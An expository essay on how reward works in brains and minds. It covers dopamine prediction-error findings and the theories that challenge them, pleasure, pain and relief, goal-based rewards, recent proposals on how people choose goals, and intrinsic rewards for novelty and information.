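*A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) compared the prediction error formula with recordings from single dopamine neurons in monkeys. In one task, a monkey had to touch a lever when a light came on to get fruit juice. Early in training, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice arrived. After several days, they fired the burst when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons fired less than usual when the juice should have come.

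Suppose the juice has a value of 1, and ignore the discount. The formula δ = r + V(s′) − V(s) then gives:

| Event | r | V(s′), just after | V(s), just before | Error | Recorded firing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unexpected juice | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | burst |
| Light, after training | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | burst |
| Expected juice | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | no change |
| Missing juice | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | pause |

The first burst comes from r, the burst at the light from V(s′), and the pause from −V(s). The light keeps causing a burst because the monkey cannot predict when it will come on. The prediction also covers when the juice will arrive. In another experiment that Schultz and colleagues cite, juice that came half a second early or late caused a burst again.

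Between 55% and 80% of the dopamine neurons responded in these ways. They responded similarly to juice and a small piece of apple, so their firing shows that something was better than expected, but not what it was. Schultz and colleagues warn that an agent with only this signal might learn to approach food when it is thirsty.

Other species show the same shift from outcome to cue. Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Encoding of Reward Prediction Error Signals*, found it in three pigeons that pecked a key for reward. Sands, Batten and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of dopamine transients in human olfactory epithelium during reward learning*, measured dopamine in the lining of the nose in healthy people and found the shift with both drinks and money. Reward learning is unlikely to happen in the nose, so this result shows when the signal occurs but not how the body uses it.

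### Where the value of the juice comes from

If dopamine neurons carry the prediction error δ, their firing cannot explain why juice is rewarding in the first place, and other parts of the brain must supply the reward r. Schultz and colleagues list "a measure of reward value" among the inputs a brain would need to calculate the error, and their model takes that measure as given.

Dopamine can still help researchers measure r. When a reward is completely unexpected, the prediction is close to zero and the error is about equal to r. *Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility* describes an experiment in which two monkeys received up to 12 different amounts of juice at unpredictable moments. The researchers had already measured how much each monkey valued different amounts. The responses of 37 neurons closely followed these valuations, with correlations of 0.94 and 0.97.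 So the signal reflected the juice's value to the monkey, which did not rise in proportion to the volume of juice.

### Switching dopamine on

An effect called blocking can be used to test whether the brain learns from the signal, which a recording cannot show. If a rat has learned that a light predicts food, and a sound then always accompanies the light, the rat learns almost nothing about the sound. The rat already expects the food when it arrives, so there is no error to learn from.

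Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013), in *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning*, created an artificial prediction error by activating rats' dopamine neurons when an expected reward arrived, and the rats then did learn about the added cue. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, add that briefly silencing the neurons acts as a negative error. Mice will also press a lever to stimulate their own dopamine neurons, and according to *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning*, some continue even when each stimulation comes with a foot shock.

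These experiments show that dopamine can drive learning, but they don't fully separate the prediction error δ from the reward r. If stimulation adds a fixed amount to the error, the prediction rises until it cancels that amount, just as it would for a larger reward. One theory of addiction makes the stronger assumption that a drug always produces a positive error, however high the prediction. If the error is always at least 0.2 and the learning rate is 0.5, the value of taking the drug rises by at least 0.1 with every dose and never levels off. Dudhabhate and Costa describe extensive debate over whether this is true.

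A more basic objection comes from *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*, which reports three experiments from 2020. Stimulating dopamine neurons helped rats connect a cue with whatever came next, even another worthless cue, but it did not make the first cue valuable. Dopamine neurons also respond when a reward changes to a different one of similar value, even though the error in value should be near zero. Perhaps dopamine helps animals learn which events follow which, and they work out the value from that, as the salt-deprived rats in the previous section seem to have done.

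### One prediction or many

In the basic theory, all dopamine neurons share one prediction of reward, the average. *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning* (Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2020) proposed that different neurons use different predictions, some optimistic and some pessimistic.

Suppose a reward is equally likely to be 0 or 10. If positive and negative errors have equal weight, the prediction settles at 5. If positive errors have four times the weight, it settles at 8, where 4 × (10 − 8) balances 8 − 0. With the weights reversed, it settles at 2. A reward of 6 would excite a neuron whose prediction is 2 and inhibit one whose prediction is 8. If the reward were always 5, all three predictions would settle at 5, so the neurons together can distinguish a gamble from a guaranteed reward with the same average.

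*Asymmetric and adaptive reward coding via normalized reinforcement learning* summarises evidence that dopamine neurons differ in the size of reward at which they switch from inhibition to excitation, and in how they weight good and bad surprises. These differences are correlated, as the theory requires, and researchers can use them to reconstruct the range of rewards an animal has been getting. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* reports similar patterns in the anterior cingulate cortex of primates. The distributional version of the theory changes the number of prediction errors, all of which are still about reward.

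### Looking back from the reward

In *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022) reject the idea that dopamine signals a prediction error. They propose that when an animal gets a reward, it looks back in memory for what came before, and that dopamine marks the events whose causes are worth learning. Suppose a tone comes before every reward, but only one tone in ten leads to a reward. The probability that a reward follows a given tone is then 10%, while the probability that a tone came before a given reward is 100%.

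In the first test, mice that had never been in an experiment received drops of sugar solution at random times, 12 seconds apart on average. The dopamine response grew with experience, although the mice licked up the sugar eagerly from the start. If dopamine signalled prediction errors, the response should have been largest for the first drops, which were the least expected. In another test, the delay between a tone and the sugar increased permanently from 3 seconds to 9. The response to the tone hardly changed, although a later reward should make the tone less valuable.

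Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, defended the view that dopamine signals prediction error. Their mice first learned that an odour led to water 75% of the time. One group then began to get extra water without warning, while another got the same extra water after a different odour. In both groups, half of all rewards now followed the first odour, so looking back from the rewards could not distinguish the groups. But licking in response to the first odour fell only in the group that got extra water without warning, and the dopamine response to that odour also fell much more in that group.

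A prediction error can explain this, because the response to the odour equals the value after the odour appears minus the value of waiting just before it. If unannounced water raises the value of waiting from 0.1 to 0.3 and the odour is worth 0.7, the error falls from 0.6 to 0.4. But the explanation works only if the model represents the time between trials correctly. A version with perfect timing wrongly predicted a drop in both groups. If researchers can adjust the model's states to fit each experiment, the theory is hard to refute.

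Two studies from 2026 support the backward-looking model. One of them, *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (Burke, Taylor and colleagues, 2026), compared gaps of 60 and 600 seconds between one reward and the next tone. The 60-second group needed 94 pairings of tone and sugar to learn, and the 600-second group needed 8.8, so both took about the same total time. Dopamine responses to the tone appeared after 36 and 3.6 pairings, respectively. The backward-looking model predicts this result. Prediction-error models don't, though they can reproduce it with a higher learning rate for widely spaced rewards.

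In *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (2026), Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues taught mice that two tones each led to sugar half the time. They then played the first tone without sugar until the mice stopped licking for it. When the sugar came back, the mice relearned within a few trials, so they had kept the memory. In a second group, sugar still followed the other tone during the phase when the first tone went unrewarded. These mice relearned the first tone only slowly, and 40% never did. If animals learn by looking back from each reward to what preceded it, every drop of sugar that arrives without the first tone weakens the link between that tone and sugar. Silencing dopamine neurons during those drops preserved the memory.

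Dudhabhate and Costa think the field is probably moving toward either greatly improving the prediction-error theory or replacing it. Any successor has to reproduce the burst, the shift and the pause, which are among the most replicated findings in neuroscience. The backward-looking model does, but it explains primary reward no better than the prediction-error theory. Jeong and colleagues assume that some events are "innately meaningful", just as Schultz and colleagues assume the reward r.

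### Liking and wanting

Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as human babies do. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge and colleagues use these reactions to measure what they call "liking". They measure "wanting" by how readily an animal approaches or works for something. They use quotation marks because neither measure proves that the animal has a conscious feeling.

In experiments published in 1989, Berridge and colleagues destroyed nearly all the dopamine supply to rats' striatum, a region involved in choosing actions. The rats stopped eating and would have starved without tube feeding, but their faces reacted normally to sugar. In 2003, Berridge's group tested mutant mice with about 70% more dopamine than usual in the spaces between their brain cells. These mice ran to a sweet reward faster and with fewer distractions, but their facial reactions showed no more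 "liking". Drugs that act on opioid receptors in a few small areas of the brain do increase these reactions.

If dopamine were pleasure, the first group of rats should have reacted less to sugar, but they didn't. Their refusal to eat is also hard to explain if dopamine is only a teaching signal. An animal without that signal can't update its values, but these rats had known for most of their lives that food was worth eating.

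More recent work suggests that dopamine motivates behaviour as well as driving learning. *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning* (Hennig, Burrell and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed recordings from mice that had already learned what an odour meant. The mice licked more on trials where the odour produced a larger dopamine response, with an average correlation of 0.33. If dopamine worked only through learning, it should mostly affect later trials. Variation in how clearly the mice smelled the odour could produce some of this correlation, but in most conditions licking also increased just after dopamine peaks between trials, when there was no odour.

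Dopamine also matters more for seeking a reward than for consuming it. Halbout, Marshall and colleagues (2019) found this difference in rats (*Mesolimbic dopamine projections mediate cue-motivated reward seeking but not reward retrieval*). In the memory experiment, the mice whose dopamine neurons Jeong and colleagues silenced still drank the sugar as usual.

### Happiness and recent surprises

People can say how they feel. In 2014 Robb Rutledge and colleagues published a model of moment-to-moment happiness, based on 26 people in a laboratory and 18,420 who played a similar game on their phones. The players chose repeatedly between a sure amount of money and a gamble, and every few rounds they rated how happy they were. The model predicts the rating after round t as

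happiness = w₀ + w₁ Σ λ^(t−j) CRⱼ + w₂ Σ λ^(t−j) EVⱼ + w₃ Σ λ^(t−j) RPEⱼ

Each sum runs over the rounds j played so far. CR is the sure amount, if the player chose it. EV is the average value of the gamble, if the player gambled, and RPE is the gamble's result minus this average. w₀ is the player's baseline, and the other ws are weights. λ, between 0 and 1, makes older rounds count less.

Suppose two players each win £1. The first took a gamble between winning and losing £1, so the expected value (EV) was 0 and the reward prediction error (RPE) is +1. The second took a gamble between winning £1 and £3, so the EV was 2 and the RPE is −1. With illustrative weights of 0.5 for EV and 0.8 for RPE, the first player's happiness rises by 0.8 and the second's by 0.2. If the effect is multiplied by a decay factor λ of 0.6 each round, the first player's increase shrinks to about 0.06 after five more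 rounds.

Recent expectations and surprises explained the happiness ratings, but total winnings did not. In the model, happiness depends on good prospects as well as surprise. The model describes responses to small sums over a few minutes, and satisfaction with life may work differently.

Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, takes the finding as support for the idea that people value prediction errors for their own sake. If an agent's predictions stay fixed for a while, its discounted errors add up to

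δ₀ + γδ₁ + γ²δ₂ + … = return − predicted return

because the predictions in between cancel, as they did for shaping bonuses. An agent that predicts its rewards correctly therefore has no further surprises to look forward to, however large the rewards are. This fits two findings that Gershman cites: lottery winners are not in general happier than other people, and people often prefer payments that rise over time even when they bring in less overall.

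But the ratings show only that surprises affect mood, not that people seek them out. If people were trying to maximise good moods, the easiest method would be to expect very little, yet Gershman himself notes that people tend to be too optimistic.

### Pain on the same scale

The simplest way to include pain in a reward function is to give it a negative value, so that a mouse can weigh a shock against a drink by adding the two. Some dopamine neurons seem to combine rewards and punishments in this way. *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal aversion in a reward-context-dependent manner* reports that unpleasant events inhibited most of the dopamine neurons recorded in mice when rewards were scarce. When one odour predicted both a reward and a punishment, the neurons' response reflected their combined value. When rewards were plentiful, unpleasant events first caused a brief excitation that hid this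 pattern.

Pauses in firing can also carry only limited information. A neuron that normally fires five times a second can fire much faster after a good surprise, but after a bad one its rate can only fall to zero, so it would be hard to tell a bad event from a terrible one by its firing. Schultz and colleagues found that puffs of air to the hand and salty water in the mouth did not cause the bursts that juice did, and that very few dopamine neurons responded to cues for unpleasant outcomes. They mention an older idea that reward and punishment depend on opposing processes, which would need a second system.

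Other parts of the brain do respond differently to good and bad things. *The Good and Bad Differentially Encoded within the Subthalamic Nucleus in Rats* describes some neurons that respond to sugar and others that respond to bitter quinine. Most of them changed their specialisation when the choice of tastes changed, so even these neurons are not fixed detectors of bad things. The quinine neurons were also responding to a bitter taste rather than to pain.

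The brain could still learn from separate signals in the same way. When Burke and colleagues tripled the time between shocks, mice needed a third as many pairings to learn that a cue predicted a shock, which matches the pattern for sugar.

### Avoidance and relief

A dog hears a warning, jumps over a barrier and escapes a shock. On later trials, it jumps as soon as it hears the warning, and no shock comes. Psychologists used to find this puzzling because nothing seemed to reinforce the jump.

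Under the prediction-error formula, the absence of a shock can be a reward. Suppose the dog has learned that the warning predicts a shock worth −1, and the far side of the barrier is worth 0. Jumping the barrier then gives an error of 0 + 0 − (−1) = +1. The dog gets a positive learning signal, which we could call relief, even though all the primary rewards in this example are zero or negative.

Each safe jump also teaches the dog that the warning is harmless. With a learning rate of 0.5, the warning's value goes from −1 to −0.5, then −0.25, and the relief shrinks with it. But in experiments that Richard Solomon and colleagues published in 1953, dogs kept jumping for hundreds of trials after the shocks had stopped, often with little sign of fear. Q-values, which give each action its own prediction, explain how the habit can outlast the fear. Jumping has a value of 0, while staying keeps its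 value of −1 because a dog that always jumps never finds out that staying is now safe.

The end of an actual pain should have a similar effect. In 2004 Hiromu Tanimoto and colleagues showed that fruit flies avoid an odour that comes before a shock but approach one that comes just after it. Edita Navratilova and colleagues reported in 2012 that numbing a wound caused dopamine release in rats and made them prefer the place where the relief had happened. Numbing had no such effect in uninjured rats.

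Relief also influences how people judge pain. Siri Leknes and colleagues found in 2013 that people rated moderately painful heat as pleasant when the alternative was much more intense pain. Suppose the moderate heat is always worth −4 and is as likely as the alternative. If the alternative is worth −8, the prediction is −6 and the error is +2. If the alternative is no pain, the prediction is −2 and the error is −2.

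Relief can't explain every effect of context. The anaesthetist Henry Beecher reported in 1956 that about a third of soldiers with serious wounds wanted a strong painkiller, compared with more than four-fifths of civilians after surgery. He thought the difference came from what the wound meant, since a wounded soldier could leave the front. The soldiers may have felt relief, but from danger rather than from pain. The groups also differed in other ways, including how recently they had been in combat.

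### What subtraction leaves out

Injured animals rest, limp and guard the wound, which a constant penalty would not make them do. If an injury subtracts 1 from the reward signal at every step, whatever the animal does, then with a discount factor of 0.9 it lowers the value of every policy by 10, and the animal should behave exactly like a healthy one. To change its behaviour, the pain must depend on what the animal does, for example by getting worse when it puts weight on the leg, or it must change the value of food, play and everything else.

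The same subtraction, which is harmless in an endless task, can change the best policy if the agent can end the task. Stopping is worth 0 and carrying on is worth −10, so the agent does best to stop unless other rewards make up the difference.

Simply adding pleasure and pain also means that enough pleasure can outweigh any injury. If a burn counts as −50 and a berry as +1, then 51 berries justify a burn. Animals do accept some pain for food, but some of their protection against injury involves no weighing. For example, a reflex pulls a person's hand away from a hot pan before they can compare anything.

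A fixed negative value also fails when animals seek out something they normally avoid. *Mesolimbic dopamine release precedes actively sought aversive stimuli in mice* (Yawata, Shikano et al., 2023) reports that mice in a bare chamber gave themselves unpleasant puffs of air more often than mice in a chamber with toys. Dopamine fell when a puff came without the mouse triggering it, but rose when the mouse had sought it. A designer could reproduce this by adding a reward for stimulation or control, but the puff would then no longer have a single fixed value.

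### Whether animals seek pleasure

Sutton's remark that animals acquire pleasure and avoid pain is a good rough description of their behavior, but a less reliable account of their reward signal. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's account of his discussion with Haas illustrates the difference with an athlete who endures painful training to achieve a goal. That example is weak, because an agent whose reward was simply pleasure minus pain would also accept some pain now for enough pleasure later. According to the same account, Sutton and Haas disagreed about exactly how reward relates to pleasure and pain.

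The experiments on "liking" and "wanting" are better evidence, because changing dopamine changed how readily animals sought food but not how much they "liked" it. So pleasure does not directly drive an animal to act. Pleasure could still be close to r. Like r, "liking" is a response to the outcome itself, and it depends on what the body needs, since the salt-deprived rats reacted to strong salt as they would to a pleasant taste.

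Even so, r must include more than "liking" a taste, because the thirsty mice in the previous section learned from water they could not taste. Nobody knows whether rehydration felt like anything to them.

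## Money, praise and goals that people set themselves

Most people who take part in learning experiments are neither hungry nor thirsty, and their reward is usually a number on a screen. Researchers sometimes squirt juice into people's mouths, as they do with monkeys, but more often they award points, pay small sums of money, show smiling faces or tell participants that a stranger approves of them. In *Characterizing a psychiatric symptom dimension related to deficits in goal-directed control*, the reward was a picture of a 25-cent coin.

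The brain seems to treat many of these rewards alike. Montague and King-Casas (2007), in *Efficient statistics, common currencies and the problem of reward-harvesting*, describe an experiment in which people learned that juice came six seconds after a light. Activity in the putamen, an area that receives a lot of dopamine, fell when the juice didn't come on time and rose when it came four seconds late. Researchers have found similar signals in nearby areas when people choose between options for money. Montague and King-Casas suggest that nearly any idea a person has may serve as a reward.

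### What "reward = 1" assumes

To fit a learning model, a researcher usually writes r = 1 for a point and r = 0 for no point. This is partly just a choice of units. Many models assume that someone choosing between A and B picks A with probability

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(Q_A − Q_B)))

where the Qs are the learned values and β measures how closely choices follow them. If the values differ by 1 and β is 2, the person picks A 88% of the time. If points mattered half as much, the values would differ by 0.5, but a β of 4 would again give 88%. The model therefore can't distinguish a person who cares little about points from one who chooses carelessly.

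The ratios between rewards are a stronger assumption. Coding ten points as 10 and one point as 1 implies that ten points are worth ten times as much on every trial, whatever else the person could have won.

In many experiments, the most rewarding option is also the one people are asked to find, so brain activity that seems to track reward may instead be tracking success at the task. Frömer and colleagues separated the two in 2019. According to *When 0 is good*, by Pan, Molinaro and Collins, the brain's value network responded strongly to outcomes that matched the goal, even when these conflicted with reward.

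### Money and approval

Psychologists usually class money, praise and good grades as secondary rewards. The behaviourist B. F. Skinner thought they become especially powerful because people receive them together with many different primary rewards. *On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2026) finds only modest experimental support for this idea.

Rigoli also asks whether a secondary reward can become an end in itself, and describes a 2005 study by Parkinson and colleagues. Rats learned that a visual cue came before sugar water. The researchers then made the sugar water unattractive by pairing it with a drug that causes sickness. The rats still pressed a lever that produced only the cue, so they were not simply pressing it to get sugar water. Rigoli concludes that the cue had entered their reward function. But a stored value would have the same effect, since the value of state 2 in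 the corridor doesn't change until the agent visits it again. Extinction also weakens cues like this one, though perhaps only in the place where the extinction occurs.

Much of the value of money still seems to depend on what it can buy. If a government announces that a banknote will be worthless tomorrow, most people will stop working for it without first having to fail repeatedly to spend it. Social approval probably depends less on other rewards. Very young children in every culture studied seek closeness and shared attention, which suggests that some social rewards are primary, even if people have to learn to value the words "well done".

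In *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement* (2021), Björn Lindström and colleagues fitted a learning model to more than a million posts by over 4,000 people, with social approval, measured in likes, as the reward. In the model, users learn how quickly likes usually come in. When the rate is high, users miss more likes by waiting, so they post again sooner. The timing of real posts matched this pattern. In an experiment with 176 people, the researchers controlled the likes and confirmed that likes affected behaviour. Likes can also bring followers and income, so the result doesn't settle whether people want them for their own sake.

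### Values that depend on the alternatives

*Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning* (Molinaro and Collins, 2023) reanalyses an experiment in which 800 people learned about pairs of symbols. In one pair, the better symbol gave 10 points 75% of the time and the worse one did so 25% of the time. Another pair had the same odds but gave 1 point. Later, people chose between the worse symbol from the first pair, worth 2.5 points on average, and the better symbol from the second, worth 0.75. They chose the symbol worth 2.5 only 42% of the time.

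One explanation is range adaptation, in which people rescale each result by the best and worst available in its context:

r′ = (r − min) / (max − min)

This rescaling makes a prize of 1 point feel as large as a prize of 10. *Reference-point centering and range-adaptation enhance human reinforcement learning* reports that it helps people learn when the sums are small or when they can only lose. PopArt served much the same purpose for Atari scores, but it keeps the numbers needed to convert its predictions back into points, whereas people seem to lose some of that information.

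Molinaro and Collins propose that people instead reward themselves for reaching a goal:

r′ = ωg + (1 − ω)r

Here g is 1 if the person picked the best option available and 0 otherwise, and ω is the weight on the goal. The fitted values of ω averaged about 0.5.

To separate the two explanations, they gave 50 people two sets of three symbols, worth about 14, 50 and 86 points. Sometimes all three symbols in a set appeared together. At other times, the 50-point symbol appeared only with the 14-point symbol in one set and only with the 86-point symbol in the other. With range adaptation, both middle symbols are worth (50 − 14)/(86 − 14) = 0.5. With the goal formula, if ω is 0.5 and 50 points count as 0.5, choosing the middle symbol earns 0.75 when the alternative is the 14-point symbol but 0.25 when it is the 86-point symbol.

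When the two middle symbols finally appeared together, 76% of choices went to the one that had often been the better option. People estimated its value at 56 points and the other's at 39. Range adaptation would predict the same preference if people treated each pair as a separate context. In a further experiment, the researchers made such separation less likely by keeping the unavailable symbol and its points on the screen, and the preference remained.

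The evidence from the other datasets is less clear. The percentages are the estimated share of people whom each model describes best:

| Experiment | People | Goal model | Range adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prizes of 1 or 10 points | 800 | 34% | 19% |
| Gains and losses of 0.1 or 1 | 60 | 45% | 52% |
| Gains and losses, including people with schizophrenia | 75 | 50% | 39% |
| Three symbols per set | 50 | 83% | 9% |

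The goal in this model is also the researchers' assumption. Molinaro and Collins acknowledge that participants may have wanted to finish quickly as well. Nobody in these experiments chose a goal freely.

### Pictures that become rewards

*Executive Function Assigns Value to Novel Goal-Congruent Outcomes* (McDougle, Ballard and colleagues, 2021) tested whether a meaningless picture can act as a reward. People learned by trial and error which choices were more likely to succeed. In one condition, success earned points. In the other, the researchers designated one of two new abstract images as the goal on each trial, and success produced that image.

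People learned from the images, though less well than from points. Brain scans showed similar prediction-error signals for images and points in areas linked to dopamine. The signals were more reliable when the prefrontal cortex, which helps people keep instructions in mind, had been more active while people were taking in the goal. In one part of the striatum, the signal for images was not statistically significant, but a direct comparison found no difference between images and points.

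A picture that someone has seen once cannot have become rewarding through repeated pairing with food or money, but it may still have been only a means to something else the person wanted. Rigoli points out that someone following an experimenter's instructions may really want to feel capable, avoid boredom or win the experimenter's admiration.

In Molinaro and Collins's *Human hacks and bugs in the recruitment of reward systems*, people had to learn which of three keys went with each of six pictures, so guessing would be right a third of the time. They averaged 79% correct when learning from points and 65% when learning from a goal image that changed on every trial. In a second experiment, where the goal image stayed the same, they averaged 79% with points and 76% with the goal image. People rarely failed to recognise the goal image, so such mistakes explain little of the difference.

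In *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning*, Molinaro and Collins (2026) investigated what makes it harder to learn from goal images. People learned less well as the number of different goal images in a block rose from one to four, even though only one mattered on any trial. They learned better when a simple rule separated the goals from the other images, such as all goals being filled shapes, than when the rule combined shape, colour and fill. Showing the goal images more often did not by itself improve learning, though it should have if the images were gaining value as ordinary secondary rewards do.

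Molinaro and Collins suggest that people first hold a new reward function in working memory, which leaves less room for learning the task. If people can reduce the function to a simple rule, they can eventually apply it without much thought. People who recognised successes faster in one condition than another also tended to learn better in it, which fits this account. But better learning could also have led to faster recognition.

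Pan and colleagues told 90 people that the goal was sometimes to get "+0" and avoid "+1". People averaged 77% correct when pursuing zeros and 83% when pursuing ones. The model that best fitted their behaviour for both goals contained no reinforcement learning. It combined working memory with a tendency to repeat whichever key the person had pressed before for that picture, whether or not it was correct. A formula with r = 1 can fit such behaviour fairly well even if the person is mostly remembering answers, so a good fit does not prove that the person learned from a reward signal.

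### Taking the hard way to a pencil

Children at play choose goals that no experimenter has set. Gershman describes an experiment that Junyi Chu and Laura Schulz published in 2023 with four- and five-year-olds. Pencils hung on a wall, some within easy reach and others so high that the children had to jump for them. When the researchers told children to fetch a pencil, most took an easy one. When the researchers suggested playing a game to get the pencil, children tended to jump for a high one.

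In the other experiment, a box of stickers lay at the end of a spiral marked on the floor. All the children told to get the stickers walked straight to the box, while most of those told to play followed the spiral.

Jumping would be a mistake if the reward were only the pencil, but efficient if the reward were reaching a high pencil. Chu and Schulz call this conditional rationality, meaning that people pursue a goal efficiently once they have it, however odd the goal is. A simpler explanation is that jumping is fun, so the effort was itself rewarding. The children may also have thought that a "game" required something unusual. In any of these cases, a researcher who set r = 1 for the pencil and subtracted a penalty for effort would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

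Adults behave similarly. Gershman mentions Bruce Masters, whose record for the most pubs visited stood at 46,495 in 2014. *Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain* (2014) proposes that people carefully weigh benefits and drawbacks when choosing a goal, but once they commit to it, progress toward it dominates what they value. That may explain why people persist, but a theory of reward also has to explain why someone adopts such a goal.

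### Goals as set points

In 2019 Keno Juechems and Christopher Summerfield proposed that reward comes from moving closer to desired internal states, which can include goals as well as bodily needs. This extends the homeostatic formula, in which reward is the fall in drive. For example, a runner who wants to cover 40 kilometres this week and has run 30 is 10 short. If drive is the square of the shortfall, it is 100. Running another 5 kilometres would reduce it to 25, for a reward of 75.

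Evolution can supply a set point for body temperature but not a target for weekly mileage. De Font-Reaulx (2026) argues in *Evidentialism about Reward* that if people learn their ultimate goals, a regress follows, because something must determine which goals are better to learn, and an ultimate goal was supposed to do that.

Rigoli suggests that people often acquire goals by imitation. For example, a child works out what an older sister is pursuing and starts to want it too. This explains where many goals come from, but not why the child copies some of the sister's goals and ignores others. If evolution had fixed the standard for choosing, perhaps by making approval rewarding, people would inherit that standard rather than copy it from someone else, though their goals would still vary.

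The set-point theory also needs a rule about changing targets. If the runner lowers the target to 30 kilometres, the drive falls from 100 to 0. If that counts as a reward, lowering the target earns more than running another 5 kilometres. If only changes in the distance run count, lowering the target earns nothing, but the runner can still choose an easy target next week.

### Choosing goals by expected surprise

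Gershman's proposal, published in December 2025, is a standard for choosing goals. He calls such a standard a "subjective function", because it depends on the state of the agent as well as on the world. For any goal g, the agent gets a reward of 1 in the goal state and 0 elsewhere. It then chooses the goal with the highest expected sum of prediction errors:

U_g(s) = 𝔼[δ₀ + γδ₁ + γ²δ₂ + …]

Each δ is the usual prediction error, here for goal g. The predictions in between cancel as before, provided they change slowly or not at all, which leaves

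U_g(s) = V_g(s) − V̂_g(s)

where V_g is the return the agent can actually expect and V̂_g is the return it predicts.

The prediction V̂ acts here just like the potential Φ in a shaping reward. It doesn't change which policy is best for a given goal, but it does affect which goal the agent picks, because each goal has its own prediction. A puzzle that someone has solved many times might have a value of 0.9 and a prediction of 0.9, so U is 0. An impossible puzzle, correctly judged impossible, also has a U of 0. A new puzzle with a value of 0.6 and a prediction of 0.2 has a U of 0.4, so the person chooses it. Once they can predict their success, U falls to 0 and they look for another puzzle.

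This fits the children's choices fairly well, since jumping has a less certain result than reaching and teaches a child more about what they can do. It fits Masters less well, since someone who has been to 46,000 pubs should find few surprises in the next one.

Under the formula, a person chooses the new puzzle only if they expect to do better than they predict, but someone who knew that their prediction was too low could simply raise it. The person therefore needs a separate estimate of their own prediction errors, perhaps based on having found similar puzzles easier than they looked. Gershman says that the framework is not yet a practical algorithm. The framework also selects only from goals that a person can already represent, and doesn't explain how anyone first thinks of a goal such as visiting a record number of pubs.

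Gershman argues that his standard is hard to cheat. Suppose a person declares every moment a success, worth a reward of 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, every state then has a value of 10. As soon as the person predicts 10, U falls to 0, so the trick works only until then. The person could try to keep expectations low by learning slowly, but Gershman replies that this would also make them worse at reaching goals.

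With U alone, though, an agent has no reason to prefer a familiar good outcome to a familiar bad one. Gershman therefore also considers a mixture:

αV + (1 − α)U = V − (1 − α)V̂

The mixture is easier to cheat. If α is 0.3, a fully predicted life in which everything counts as success is worth 0.3 × 10 = 3. No other fully predicted goal can be worth more, and this one takes no effort. The person would abandon it only for a goal that offered a large enough surprise. Gershman suggests that people may differ in α, and so in how prone they are to deceive themselves. He also notes that natural selection limits such self-deception, since an animal that found falling off cliffs rewarding would be likely to die early.

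### Reward as evidence

De Font-Reaulx proposed a different answer in May 2026. In standard reinforcement learning, the agent learns from the reward signal and also tries to maximise it. In De Font-Reaulx's account, the agent still learns from the signal, but only as evidence about a hidden quantity called "basic value", which is what the mind is trying to obtain. Light on the retina is similarly evidence about an object's distance, but isn't the distance itself.

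Suppose someone thinks a new food is equally likely to have high or low basic value. It has an 80% chance of tasting good if its value is high and a 40% chance if its value is low. After a good first bite, the probability of high value rises to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.4), or about 67%. If the person knows they have taken a drug that makes everything taste good, a good taste is equally likely in both cases, so the probability of high value stays at 50%.

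This gives a direct reason not to declare everything rewarding. Artificially producing the signal doesn't create any basic value, and a person who knows where the signal came from can discount it, as they can an optical illusion. The theory also explains how someone can want a doughnut less after reading that it contains 600 calories, without tasting anything. But people who know that a drug is causing their pleasure can still crave the drug. De Font-Reaulx could reply that some illusions persist after we understand them, though the theory would then need to predict which signals people can discount.

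The regress stops because the target, basic value, never changes. When people seem to adopt new ultimate goals, they have formed new beliefs about where basic value lies. De Font-Reaulx defines basic value by its role in the mind, as the quantity that regulates motivation, and says that nothing in the world has to correspond to it. A man could organise his life around holiness even if there were no such thing. But if nothing has to make his estimates of basic value true, it is hard to say what makes a signal misleading.

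The mathematics depends on there being true values, which ordinary temporal-difference learning will find, under standard conditions, if the signal equals basic value on average. In de Font-Reaulx's example, this last condition fails because basic value depends on healthy eating but the signal responds to sugar. More experience of sugar will not correct the error, so the person has to learn from something else, such as the calorie label. The label helps only if the person already has some idea of how calories relate to basic value, and the theory does not yet explain where that idea comes from.

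## Rewards for novelty, surprise, information and understanding

In de Font-Reaulx's example, a calorie label makes someone want a doughnut less because it gives them information about the doughnut's value. A designer can also reward an agent for gaining information, whatever it is about. Researchers have proposed formulas that reward visiting unfamiliar states, failing to predict what happens, changing beliefs, learning to predict better and finding shorter descriptions of past experience. Another formula, empowerment, rewards control over what happens next.

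### Three levers

Suppose an agent can press any of three levers, each of which tosses a coin. The agent knows that lever A's coin always lands heads and that lever B's coin is fair. Lever C's coin lands heads with a probability of either 0.9 or 0.1, and the agent initially considers the two probabilities equally likely.

The surprise of a result with probability p is −log₂ p bits. A result that is certain has a surprise of 0 bits, the result of a fair coin toss has 1 bit, and a result with a one-in-four chance has 2 bits. The table gives average values, all in bits except the count bonus. Learning progress is the fall in average surprise from one press to the next.

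| Press | Count bonus, 1/√n | Surprise | Information gain | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C, first | 1 | 1 | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| A, second | 0.71 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, second | 0.71 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C, second | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.09 |

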